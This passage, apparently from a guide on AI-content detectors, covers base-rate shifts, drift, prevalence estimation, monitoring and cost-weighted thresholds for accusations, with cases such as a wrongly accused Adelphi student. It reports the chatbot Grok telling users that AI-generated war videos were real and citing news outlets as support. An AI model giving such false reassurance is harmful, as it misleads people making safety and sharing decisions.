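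A score threshold can also become wrong when the mix of content changes. Suppose a school opens an inquiry when an essay is at least 95% likely to be AI-made, and its detector's scores match the true probability when half of the essays are AI-made. For that mix, the school should set the threshold at a score of 95%. If only 5% of essays are AI-made, it needs a score of about 99.7%, and if 80% are, about 83% is enough. A school that keeps the threshold at 95% will open inquiries on weak evidence in the first years of AI use, when few essays are AI-made, and may ignore strong evidence later, when most are.

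### Estimating the new mix from unlabelled items

The correction needs the new base rate, which users often don't know. Saerens and colleagues showed how to estimate it from a batch of new items without knowing which are AI-made. Their method is a case of *expectation–maximization*, or EM:

1. Start with the old base rate as a guess.
2. Use the odds formula to correct every item's probability to that guess.
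3. Average the corrected probabilities, and take the average as the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Each round of EM makes the observed scores at least as probable as before, and most rounds make them more probable. Suppose the example detector flags 10% of a batch and gives only a verdict for each item. If half the items were AI-made, a flagged item would have a 98.9% probability of being AI-made, and a passed item 9.2%. These probabilities average 18% over the batch, so the estimated share of AI-made items falls from 50% to 18%. The next rounds give 11.5%, 10.4% and 10.2%, and the estimate settles at 10.1%, which matches the Rogan–Gladen formula. EM is more useful when the detector gives a full range of scores, because it can then use the difference between a borderline item and an obvious one.

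Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data split evenly between two classes, then tested it on batches with other mixes. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the Rogan–Gladen formula estimated 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, EM estimated 85.6% and the formula 80.9%. Both methods' estimates were too close to 50%, but EM's errors were smaller. At the 10% mix, correcting the network's outputs with EM's estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that using the true mix would have given.

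The method depends on good probabilities. If a detector scores every item exactly 0 or 1, the odds formula can't change any of the scores, so EM returns the share of items flagged, including all the false flags. This is a practical concern because GPTZero's scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1.

EM also assumes that scores change only when the proportion of AI-made content changes. If students switch to a new model and half of its essays score exactly like human ones, EM's estimate of the number of AI-made essays will halve, even if the true number stays the same.

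A chat assistant has no training set with a known mix of AI-made and authentic items, so EM has no old base rate to correct from. One substitute is the model's *implicit prior*, the average probability it gives to each answer over a set of typical items. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option a user lists. They had it sort financial news, hate speech, questions and requests to digital assistants into categories, and changed the mix of categories by resampling the test items. None of the tasks was AI detection.

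EM with the implicit prior reduced the gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, the two tasks where the gap was widest. It had no clear effect on the other three. On hate speech, the average gap after a shift fell only from 27 points to about 25. Recalibrating the model on labelled examples before applying EM reduced the gap to 7 points. Most of the error was there before the mix changed, so correcting for the mix can't remove it. A school that wants usable probabilities from a chat assistant should therefore start by recalibrating it on labelled essays.

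### When the content changes too

In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) audited a well-known detector of AI-made speech. Using recordings from the 2019 benchmark it was trained for, they set its threshold so that it flagged genuine recordings and missed fakes at the same rate, 0.21%. They then applied that threshold to In-the-Wild, a more realistic collection of 31,779 recordings, 63% of them genuine. The detector flagged 78.7% of the genuine recordings and missed 0.3% of the fakes.

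A change in the mix of genuine and AI-made recordings can't explain this, because the mix doesn't affect the false-positive rate. The genuine recordings had changed, and their scores had moved to the wrong side of the threshold. The detector could still rank recordings fairly well. With the best threshold for the new collection, both error rates would have been 11.2%, but finding that threshold requires labelled recordings.

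Zhou and Wang tried seven ways to repair the detector without labels. The most successful method treats the quarter of recordings with the most genuine-looking scores as genuine and the quarter with the most fake-looking scores as fake, then fits a new boundary between them. On In-the-Wild, this cut the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%, but the detector still flagged 47.3% of genuine speech. If 5% of recordings were fake, about 10% of the recordings it flagged would be fake, compared with 6% before the repair.

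On a second collection, the same repair made the detector accept every recording as genuine, although 96% were fake. The method assumes that the two classes are roughly balanced, but this collection had so few genuine recordings that even the quarter it treated as genuine were mostly fakes. The result depended partly on where the fitting stopped. When the researchers let it run to the end, the average error was 17.4%, no better than the 17.1% without any repair. None of the seven methods reliably helped on both collections, so anyone using one should first test it on at least two different mixes of genuine and fake recordings.

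Even when the labels are known, recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order can't improve a detector's ability to separate the classes, as Zhou and Wang prove. It can only move the threshold to a better place.

Image detectors tend to err in the opposite direction. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on a mix of half real images and half images from generators the detectors had not been trained on. The detectors often called the fake images real. The researchers think detectors learn to spot the flaws of the generators they were trained on and default to "real" when those flaws are missing.

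They corrected this by adding the same number to every score, which amounts to moving the threshold. They chose the number using 100 images from the new collection. With labels for those images, average accuracy rose by 2 to 10 percentage points on one benchmark and by 5 to 16 on another. The detector RINE gained the most, rising from 81.8% to 97.9%. Without labels, the gains were 1 to 16 points.

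These gains show how much can depend on the threshold, but they may not carry over to ordinary use. The generators date from about 2022 or earlier, and with modern images the detectors in *LAION-Mobile* couldn't separate the classes well at any threshold. The version without labels also sets the threshold at a point that balances the distribution of scores, which works when half of the images are fake. In the simplest form, that point is the average score. If 95% of the images were real, the average would fall among the real images' scores, and the detector would flag many of them as fake.

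In Yang and colleagues' model, the correction added to the scores is the sum of two terms, one for the new mix of real and fake content and one for the new appearance of the fakes. A user who knows only the size of the correction can't tell how much of it comes from each change.

Drift can also make a detector flag more authentic content while it catches nearly the same share of fakes. In *PairCLIP-SWA*, Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of fake face images and kept the version that did best on a validation set, with 98.4% accuracy. On 10,905 other images from the same source, its accuracy was 88.9%. It caught 98.7% of the fakes, almost the same share as before, but the share of genuine photographs it flagged rose from 2.2% to 21.1%. At a 5% base rate, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from about 71% to about 20%.

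Accuracy fell noticeably in this test because half of the images were real. On a site where 90% of the images are fake, the same change would lower accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.7%, and the site's operator could easily miss that one genuine photograph in five was being flagged.

### People miss more fakes when fakes are rare

A change in prevalence alone doesn't change a detector's error rates, but it does change people's. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed the target 7% of the time when it was in half of the images and 30% of the time when it was in 1% of them. As targets become rarer, searchers become less willing to say that one is present. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and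 airport screeners are affected too.

How common fakes are also affects how people judge authenticity. In *You shall not pass*, participants checked faces against identity documents. They made more errors on mismatched pairs when those were 20% of the total, and more on matching pairs when those were 20%. So people may wrongly reject more genuine items when fakes become common. Josephs (2023) found that viewers were more likely to be fooled by deepfake videos when deepfakes were rare. Short videos, poor image quality and divided attention had the same effect.

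A reviewer's error rates from a balanced test are therefore a poor guide to everyday work. If 100 of 10,000 items are fake and a reviewer missed 7% of fakes in the test, we would expect 7 misses. If the effect is as large as in the 2005 experiment, the reviewer will miss 30. The 1,667 adults who judged portraits in Kim and colleagues' study saw equal numbers of real and AI images, so they would probably miss a larger share of AI portraits among ordinary profile pictures.

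The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped searchers find more rare targets: short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms. An organization that uses human reviewers can at least measure the problem by adding known fakes to their queue at a realistic rate and counting how many they miss.

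### Monitoring a detector in use

A school or company that uses a detector regularly should record, for each item:

- the raw score as well as the verdict
- the detector's version and threshold
- the date, language, length and type of item
- why someone submitted it
- anything that later comes to light about who or what made it

The last of these is biased, because people investigate flagged items far more often than unflagged ones. Also investigating a random sample of unflagged items reduces this bias.

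The log alone can't always distinguish a prevalence shift from drift, because it would look the same if AI-made essays started to score like human ones as it would if there were fewer of them. More unlabelled essays won't help, so the school also needs two control sets of essays whose origin it knows: recent authentic essays, such as those students wrote under supervision, and essays that staff generate with the models students currently use. The school can also retest the same pre-ChatGPT essays after a software update. If their results change, the update is responsible.

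It makes sense to rerun the controls and re-estimate the base rate at the start of each term, after a software update, when a popular new model comes out, and when the flagged share changes by too much to be chance. For a school that checks 1,000 essays a month and usually flags 5%, a difference of more than about two percentage points between months is unlikely to be chance.

Comparing estimates from two thresholds is an easy way to check for drift without labels. If only the mix of human and AI-made essays has changed, the two estimates should agree, apart from chance. Suppose the detector has a second, stricter threshold, with 80% sensitivity and a 0.2% false-positive rate. If 5% of essays are AI-made, it flags 5.5% of them at the ordinary threshold and 4.2% at the stricter one, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 5% from either figure. If human writing then drifts so that the false-positive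 rate at the ordinary threshold rises to 3%, and nothing else changes, the formula gives about 7% from the ordinary threshold but still 5% from the stricter one.

| Check | Only the mix changed | AI-made items changed | Authentic items changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recent authentic controls flagged | Same | Same | Usually changes |
| Share of new AI-made controls caught | Same | Usually changes | Same |
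| Scores of all items | Same two clusters, in new proportions | AI cluster moves or spreads | Authentic cluster moves or spreads |
| Base-rate estimates from two thresholds | Agree | Often disagree | Often disagree |

With enough labelled items, a user can also measure how much of a decline came from a change in the mix of items and how much from changes in the items themselves. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a fake-news detector, which looks for false articles rather than AI-written ones, on some topics and tested it on others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are right, fell from 0.99 to 0.81. When Verma randomly removed real articles to restore the original mix of real and fake, the score rose to 0.94. The new mix therefore caused most of the decline, and changes in the articles caused the remaining 0.05. A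 larger model did better on the original topics but scored only 0.69 on the new ones even with the original mix, so changes in the articles affected it much more.

Vendors can also examine how the detector represents recordings internally. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) compare the detector's representation of each recording with those of the genuine and fake recordings it was trained on. If a recording resembles only one of the two groups, the detector's verdict stands. If it resembles both or neither, a human reviews it.

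In tests of four detectors on three collections, the share of fakes that the system accepted without review fell below 1% in every case. For one detector on In-the-Wild, that share fell from 61.7% to 0.02%, but the system sent 79.5% of all recordings to reviewers. Even when the new recordings came from the benchmark a detector was trained for, the system sent between 18% and 81% of them to review, partly because genuine recordings had drifted too. A bank could hardly review four out of five calls, so at these settings the monitor is more useful as an alarm for the whole system than as a filter for individual recordings.

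If only the share of AI-made essays has changed, the odds formula is enough. If authentic essays have drifted, the school can reset the threshold using recent authentic essays, then measure the sensitivity again. If AI-made essays have drifted, a new threshold helps only while their scores stay separate from those of authentic essays. Once the scores overlap heavily, the school needs a different detector.

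## Weighing false accusation against false reassurance

Whether a user should act on a flag depends on both how likely the flagged item is to be AI-made and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A flag that is right 91% of the time is a good reason to look at an essay again, but perhaps not to fail the student.

### What a false accusation costs

In November 2024, a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave a zero to an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, and reported Newby for using AI. The evidence was a score of 100% from Turnitin's detector. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave 0%. The university upheld the charge and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The family hired a lawyer because a second alleged offense could have meant expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism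 accusation and wins*.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a Nassau County Supreme Court judge annulled the finding 14 months after the accusation and ordered the university to expunge it. The judgment doesn't settle who wrote the essay, although CBS News reported that the court found Newby had not used AI. The judge ruled that a later email from the professor had undermined the charge. The university had also ignored the other two detector results, denied Newby an adviser and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal.

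A false accusation can harm a student even after they are cleared. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes Madeleine, a nursing student whom the Australian Catholic University took six months to clear. During that time the transcript read "results withheld", which Madeleine thinks is partly why no graduate job came through. Internal documents show nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals at the university in 2024, about 90% of them for AI use. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated" but says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. We can't tell how many students in the dismissed cases were innocent, or how many in the remaining cases were.

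An investigation can hurt a student whatever the outcome. In a survey described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), 22 students whose universities had investigated them for misconduct reported extreme anxiety. The sample is tiny, and the alleged misconduct wasn't necessarily AI use.

Publicity is harder to reverse than a grade. A University of Michigan student who is suing over discipline for AI use can't do so anonymously, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), so contesting the charge publicly ties the student's name to it. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth quotes a critic who rescanned three *Wall Street Journal* op-eds that a research paper had publicly linked to AI. On the rescan, Pangram's detector rated one of them 100% human. The software may have changed between scans, but the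 writers had already been publicly named.

Many Chinese universities set a limit on the detector's percentage score instead of investigating. Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Universities' AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives*, found limits of 20% to 40% for undergraduate theses. The detector flagged one postgraduate's descriptions of original experiments, and the student spent 780 yuan (about $110) on revisions and retests to get under the limit. The reporters also submitted an article written entirely by the AI model DeepSeek, and one commercial detector gave it 0%. Some companies that supply these checks also sell a service that lowers the score, according to Rest of World, so they can profit from their own false flags.

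Falsely calling a news photograph fake can harm people the accuser has never met. In February 2026, US strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, most of them children. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. Fact-checkers later verified the photograph. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that the accusation left the victims having to prove that their grief was real. They also describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza who was raising money online for food. Strangers decided he was AI-generated because the English embroidered on a blanket was garbled, as it often is on cheap textiles.

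### What false reassurance costs

Chatbots have made the opposite mistake in the same conflict. Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, insisted that an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv was real and cited Newsweek and Reuters in support, according to the BBC's verification team (TechBriefly, 2026). Many users were asking Grok to check claims about the war. Mentions of it rose to 1.8 million on the first day of the February strikes, from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster.

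Grok had made a similar mistake a year earlier. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok called an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings real and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had reported real strikes, and Grok treated their reports as evidence for the video. Such false reassurance is especially likely in a war, because genuine reports of attacks can seem to confirm fake footage of them.

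People misled in this way may share the video or make decisions about their own safety based on it. The harm is spread over many people, and a correction reaches only some of them. The amount of harm also varies widely with the content. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that Grok identified an AI-generated anaconda several hundred meters long as real in replies to users. That error probably did very little harm.

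When false reassurance leads to fraud, the loss can fall on a single victim. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, and the employee transferred about $25 million to the criminals. The employee had been suspicious of the original message but was reassured by the familiar faces. No software had judged the call authentic. Money sent this way is usually gone within hours.

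Checking such a call takes little effort by comparison. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told the US Senate in 2023 about a call in which a voice like her daughter's cried for help and a man demanded a million-dollar ransom. Other people made a few phone calls and found the daughter safe. Nobody established whether the voice was a clone, but checking would have been worthwhile even if the chance of that was small.

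When a teacher misses an AI-written essay, the harm is hard to see. The student learns less, honest classmates look worse by comparison, and employers can rely a little less on the degree. Each harm is small for any one person and no one appeals against it, so a school that judges its policy by complaints will hear mostly about false accusations. In publishing, the Authors Guild warned about both kinds of error in May 2026, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). It said that an author can lose a contract and a reputation over a false positive, while authors and the industry can lose readers' trust over a false negative.

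### Deriving the bar

Let P be the probability that an item is AI-made, given all the evidence so far. Let C_FP be the cost of treating an authentic item as AI-made, and C_FN the cost of treating an AI-made item as authentic. If the user treats the item as AI-made, that is a mistake only if the item is authentic, so the expected cost is

(1 − P) × C_FP

If the user treats it as authentic, the expected cost is

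P × C_FN

Treating the item as AI-made is cheaper when (1 − P) × C_FP is less than P × C_FN, which rearranges to

P > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the *bar* that the probability must exceed. Pauker and Kassirer (1975) derived the same rule for doctors in *Therapeutic Decision Making*. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat it if its probability exceeds a bar set by the harm of treating a healthy person and the benefit of treating a sick one.

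How sure a checker should be before making an accusation depends only on how much worse a false accusation is than a miss. If it is n times as bad, the probability that the content is inauthentic should be above n/(n + 1), which is 50% for n = 1, 91% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 99. A school can choose n by asking how many AI-written essays it would let through to spare one honest student an accusation.

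The same rule works with likelihood ratios. The odds that the item is AI-made must exceed C_FP / C_FN, and those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. With a base rate p, the user should act when

likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − p) / p

Users therefore need stronger evidence when false accusations are costly and when AI-made items are rare.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people often write down contradictory costs because they measure them from different starting points. The safest way to avoid this is to compare the wrong action with the right action for the same item. For example, if catching an AI-written essay prevents harm worth five hours of staff time but requires a three-hour hearing, missing it is a net loss of two hours, because the miss also saves the hearing.

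The harm of a mistake depends on the action taken, so the same essay can require more evidence for one action than for another. Asking a student to talk through the argument takes a few minutes of an honest student's time, while a formal charge can take months. Neil Clarke, the editor of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." This makes sense, because magazines reject most stories anyway and a rejection doesn't harm the writer's reputation. But a mistaken rejection can still lose a writer work. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw believes that false flags on a writing sample lost her a book proposal, although the client says that experience and fit decided it.

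Teachers sometimes accuse students at probabilities that are hard to justify on any plausible view of how bad each error is. NPR (2025) describes Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland whose teacher sent an accusation with a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability of AI use. Even if that number was a true probability, the assignment was more than twice as likely to be authentic as AI-made. Accusing Ostovitz would make sense only if missing an AI-written assignment was at least 2.25 times as bad as falsely accusing a student.

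The ratio of the two harms doesn't determine how much effort a decision deserves. If both mistakes were 100 times as harmful, the bar would stay the same, but the decision would deserve more checking. For a photograph of children's graves, both mistakes are terrible, so the bar may well be near 50%, but a fact-checker should be willing to spend days investigating before acting.

### A flagged essay and an unflagged phone call

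The detector in the running example has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. If a false accusation is 20 times as bad for a school as a miss, an accusation is justified only if the probability that it is correct exceeds 20/21, or about 95%.

If 10% of essays are AI-made, a flagged essay has a 91% probability of being AI-made, which is below the threshold for acting on it. If the school acted on every flag, it would make 90 false accusations and miss 100 AI-made essays per 10,000. Counting each false accusation as 20 misses, the total is 90 × 20 + 100 = 1,900 misses, compared with only 1,000 if the school ignored the detector. If half of the essays are AI-made, a flagged essay has a 99% probability of being AI-made, which is above the threshold. The total from acting on every flag is then 50 × 20 + 500 = 1,500 misses, compared with 5,000 from ignoring the detector.

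Base rates of 50% and 10% are both realistic, depending on what counts as AI-made. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, cites Turnitin figures for October 2025 to April 2026, when the company's detector found some AI use in 53.6% of Australian submissions and more than 80% AI writing in 10% of them. A school that bans all AI use faces a base rate near 50%, and one that objects only to essays written mostly by AI faces a rate near 10%.

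Nobody has measured the factor of 20, so it helps to work out the ratio at which the decision changes. That ratio equals the odds that a flagged item is AI-made. At a 10% base rate the odds are 10 to 1, so acting on a flag makes sense only if a false accusation is less than 10 times as bad as a miss. At a 50% base rate, the limit rises to 90 times.

Suppose someone who sounds like a relative calls to ask for money. Treating the call as fake means hanging up and calling the relative's usual number. If the caller was genuine, the person loses a few minutes and feels some embarrassment. If the voice was a clone and the person pays, the loss may be 50 times as bad, or far more. At 50 times, the bar for treating the call as fake is a 1/51 chance that it is, or about 2%.

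If half of such calls are clones and a detector with the same error rates passes this one as authentic, the probability that it is a clone is still 9%. That is well above the bar, so the person should call back. For every 10,000 such calls, the detector passes 500 clones and 4,950 genuine callers. Calling back all 5,450 wastes 4,950 checks. Trusting the detector misses 500 clones, which is as bad as 25,000 wasted checks, since each missed clone counts as 50.

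In this case the detector's verdict makes no difference, because the person should call back either way. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) examined this situation in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. A test is useful only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, even a positive result shouldn't lead to treatment, and above the upper one, even a negative result shouldn't prevent it.

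For the detector in the running example, the likelihood-ratio rule gives both points. With the school's costs, the verdict can change the decision only if between about 18% and 99.5% of essays are AI-made. With the caller's costs, between about 0.02% and 17% of calls must be clones. The same detector can therefore be useful for phone calls but not essays at a base rate of 10%, and for essays but not phone calls at 50%. If running the test takes money or time, both ranges become narrower.

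### Other ways to set a threshold

A user who sees the detector's scores, and not only its verdict, can also move the threshold. This can help a lot, because a flag's likelihood ratio of 90 describes flagged items as a group. If the scores for authentic and AI-made items form two bell curves of equal width, an item that only just reaches the threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 6.6. At a 50% base rate, an essay with that score has an 87% chance of being AI-made, which is below the school's 95% bar, although flagged essays as a group clear it.

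To minimize the expected cost, the school should place the threshold where an essay's own probability equals the bar. The table compares this with other common rules on the same pair of bell curves, with a false accusation counted as 20 misses. Each cell gives false accusations and misses per 10,000 essays, then the total cost:

| Rule for the threshold | 10% AI-made | 50% AI-made |
|---|---|---|
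| Flag nothing | 0 and 1,000: 1,000 | 0 and 5,000: 5,000 |
| Youden's index, or equal error rates | 321 and 36: 6,456 | 178 and 178: 3,738 |
| Probability above 0.5 | 71 and 116: 1,536 | 178 and 178: 3,738 |
| False-positive rate capped at 1% | 90 and 100: 1,900 | 50 and 500: 1,500 |
| False-positive rate capped at 0.1% | 9 and 302: 482 | 5 and 1,512: 1,612 |
| Lowest expected cost | 5 and 358: 458 | 21 and 826: 1,246 |

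*Youden's index*, which Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950, is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Many researchers choose the threshold that maximizes it, as Jabarian and Imas did for each genre. An item scoring at that threshold is equally likely to get that score whether a person or an AI model made it. This threshold minimizes the total harm from errors only if a false accusation is p/(1 − p) times as bad as a miss, where p is the share of items that are AI-made. If 10% of essays are AI-made, the school would have to consider a miss nine times as bad as a false accusation. With the school's actual weighting of the two errors, using this threshold does more than six times as much harm as having no detector.

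The *equal-error threshold* makes the false-positive rate equal to the miss rate. Researchers who test image and voice detectors often use it because the shared error rate summarizes a detector in one number. In this example it coincides with Youden's threshold because the curves have equal width. It ignores error costs and prevalence, so although it is reasonable for comparing detectors in a laboratory, it is a poor choice for running one in a school.

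A cutoff of 0.5 on a calibrated probability takes the base rate into account and minimizes the total number of mistakes, so it is the right choice if a false accusation and a false reassurance are equally bad. On a raw score, 0.5 has no such meaning, because each vendor's scale is different.

The user can instead cap the false-positive rate at the highest level they will tolerate, then catch as many AI-made items as possible without exceeding it. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that the best way to do this is to flag the items with the highest likelihood ratios. The user doesn't need to know the base rate or put a number on the harm of each kind of error. Jabarian and Imas recommend such "policy caps" for comparing detectors, because a 1% cap means the same thing for every product, unlike a score of 0.9.

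The tests capped the share of human passages a detector could falsely flag. Tightening the cap to between 0.5% and 1% hardly changed how much AI text Pangram's detector missed. Even at the strictest cap, 0.01%, it missed only about 1% of the text from most AI models. OriginalityAI's and GPTZero's detectors missed much less AI text at a 1% cap than at 0.01%. But the tests included only 1,992 human passages, so a detector could meet the 0.01% cap only by falsely flagging none of them.

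*Net benefit* brings the costs back in. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced it in *Decision Curve Analysis* to judge whether a medical prediction model does patients any good. For N items and a bar t, it is

net benefit = (correct flags / N) − (false flags / N) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is the cost ratio, so the formula subtracts false flags, weighted by that ratio, from correct ones. Flagging nothing always scores 0. With the school's bar, the detector in the running example, at its original threshold, scores −0.09 at a 10% base rate and 0.35 at 50%. A score of 0.35 means the detector is as useful as one that catches 35 AI-made essays in every 100 submitted and never accuses anyone falsely.

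For the phone calls, flagging every call has a net benefit of 0.49 and following the detector has a net benefit of 0.45, so calling back every time is better. Net benefit ranks the options in the same order as expected cost. Its main advantage is that you can plot it for a range of thresholds, which is useful when the people involved disagree about the costs. The result still depends on the base rate.

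### Whether to cap false positives or minimize cost

The best argument for a cap is that it protects each honest person regardless of what everyone else does. A student who writes every essay alone faces a risk equal to the false-positive rate, and under a fixed cap that risk stays the same when classmates start to use AI. Under the lowest-cost rule, the risk rises as AI-made essays become more common, because each flag is then more likely to be right and the school lowers the threshold. In the example, an honest essay's risk of a false flag is 0.06% if 10% of essays are AI-made, 0.4% if half are and 2.1% if 90% are. An honest student could reasonably object when other people's cheating makes them 36 times as likely to be accused.

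A cap on the false-positive rate is also easier to check, because a school can measure that rate on old essays. The base rate is uncertain and changes every term, and people may never agree on a cost ratio.

But a cap doesn't ensure that accusations are right. If 1% of essays are AI-made, about half of the essays flagged under a 1% cap are authentic, and if no one is using AI, all of them are. A fixed cap also implies a judgment about how bad a false accusation is compared with a miss, because each cap minimizes total harm for some ratio of the two. In the example, a 1% cap does so at a 10% base rate only if a false accusation is about 0.7 times as bad as a miss. Few teachers who chose that cap to protect students would agree with that. At a 90% base rate, the same cap implies that a false accusation is about 59 times as bad as a miss.

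These weaknesses appear under opposite conditions, which suggests using both rules. A school can calculate the lowest-cost threshold and then raise it if the false-positive rate exceeds the 1% cap. When AI-made essays are rare, the lowest-cost threshold is already stricter than the cap and keeps false accusations from making up a large share of the total. When they are common, the cap is stricter and limits the share of honest students who are accused. Using both rules misses more AI-made essays than the lowest-cost rule alone, but only when AI use is widespread.

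The guarantee depends on the quality of the test behind it, so the cap should apply to each group of students that the school can measure, not just to the average. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap in education would let students use tools like Grammarly, since the detector would be unlikely to flag writing corrected with them. This is true only if the school includes corrected essays when it sets the threshold, because even Pangram's detector often flags human essays with minor AI corrections.

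### Whether any false accusation is acceptable

Some people reject any trade-off between the two errors. Lin, interviewed by The Young Reporter, a student magazine in Hong Kong, says, "An error rate of 0.01% is a lot," and considers Turnitin's claimed false-positive rate of below 1% unacceptable in a school.

In the formula, refusing to accept any false accusation means making C_FP infinite, which raises the threshold to 100%. No evidence about authorship reaches that. A teacher who recognizes a change of style can be wrong, draft histories can mislead, and people have confessed to things they didn't do. Taken literally, this view rules out every accusation of cheating, including those made before AI detectors existed. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a school that checks 10,000 honest essays should expect about one false flag. How serious that is depends on what happens to the flagged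 student.

A more moderate position, that no one should be punished based on a detector's result alone, is easy to defend. Turnitin itself tells customers not to use its detector as the sole basis for action against a student. The Australian Catholic University says it immediately dismissed any case where Turnitin's detector was the only evidence, but Bergin saw emails indicating that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

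For this policy to protect students, the inquiry must be much less harmful than the punishment. If the school withholds results for six months while it investigates, or demands search histories, a false flag does serious damage before anyone reaches a verdict. The school should count that damage when deciding whether to open an inquiry. Schools can also lower C_FP by asking questions quickly and privately and by not marking the transcript in the meantime. They can then open an inquiry on weaker evidence without treating honest students worse.

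### Legal standards of proof

Courts have faced the same trade-off for centuries. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Kaplan (1968) derived the general formula for trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*.

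Civil courts in the United States mostly require a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning a claim must be more than 50% likely to be true. This suits a dispute over money, where a wrong verdict costs either side the same amount. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard, and criminal courts require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". Courts usually refuse to put numbers on these phrases, but for *Burdens of Proof*, McCauliff (1982) asked US federal judges to do so. Their answers averaged about 55%, 75% and 90%, respectively.

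Adelphi's code of conduct requires a preponderance of the evidence. If that means a probability above 50%, a flag from the detector in the running example is enough whenever more than about 1.1% of essays are AI-made. A 50% threshold is right only if a false accusation is no worse than a miss. That may be roughly true when the penalty is a three-hour workshop, but not when a second finding can lead to expulsion. A university could use a preponderance for small penalties and a higher standard for anything that stays on a student's record.

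The University at Buffalo uses the same standard but says that instructors need evidence beyond the detector to meet it, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. The university may not trust the advertised error rates, or it may think that a probability above 50% isn't enough for a fair finding, whatever its source.

Cohen (1977) illustrates that problem in *The Probable and the Provable* with a rodeo where only 499 of the 1,000 spectators paid to enter. A random spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet almost nobody thinks the organizers should win a lawsuit against that person. The Australian figures raise the same problem. If 53.6% of submissions contain some AI writing and a university bans all of it, a panel that used a 50% threshold could find against any student without opening the essay. The expected-cost rule, which also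 permits this, is sensible for phone calls, where treating everyone as a suspect does little harm, but plainly unfair to students.

Legal scholars disagree about what is missing in such cases. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, suggest that good evidence should depend on the truth, so that it would probably have been different if the accused were innocent. The number of gatecrashers would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. A detector's flag meets this test better, because an honest essay would usually have passed. But a panel that starts from a high base rate may be relying mostly on what other students did. It can guard against this by also requiring strong evidence about the individual student, for instance evidence that would meet the standard of proof even if only a small minority of students used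 AI.

Some evidence of this kind needs no detector. A court in Dubai upheld a student's dismissal from a master's program over an AI-written thesis. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that the thesis cited fabricated references. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, and a student who has read the sources seldom invents one.

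## Gathering more evidence before judging

If 5% of 10,000 essays are AI-made, the detector in the running example flags 545 of them, and 95 of those flags are false. About 83% of the flags are correct, which is below the 95% the school requires for an accusation, but the detector has cut the number of essays that need a closer look from 10,000 to 545. Doctors use screening tests in the same way. They give everyone a cheap test, then follow up a positive result with a better test before any treatment.

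Following up on flags can correct false accusations, but it can't catch the 50 AI-made essays that the detector missed, because nobody is checking the 9,455 essays it didn't flag.

### What a second detector adds

A teacher with a flagged essay may want to try another detector. A second flag multiplies the odds by a new likelihood ratio, which has to describe essays that the first detector has already flagged:

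P(second flag | AI-made, first flag) / P(second flag | authentic, first flag)

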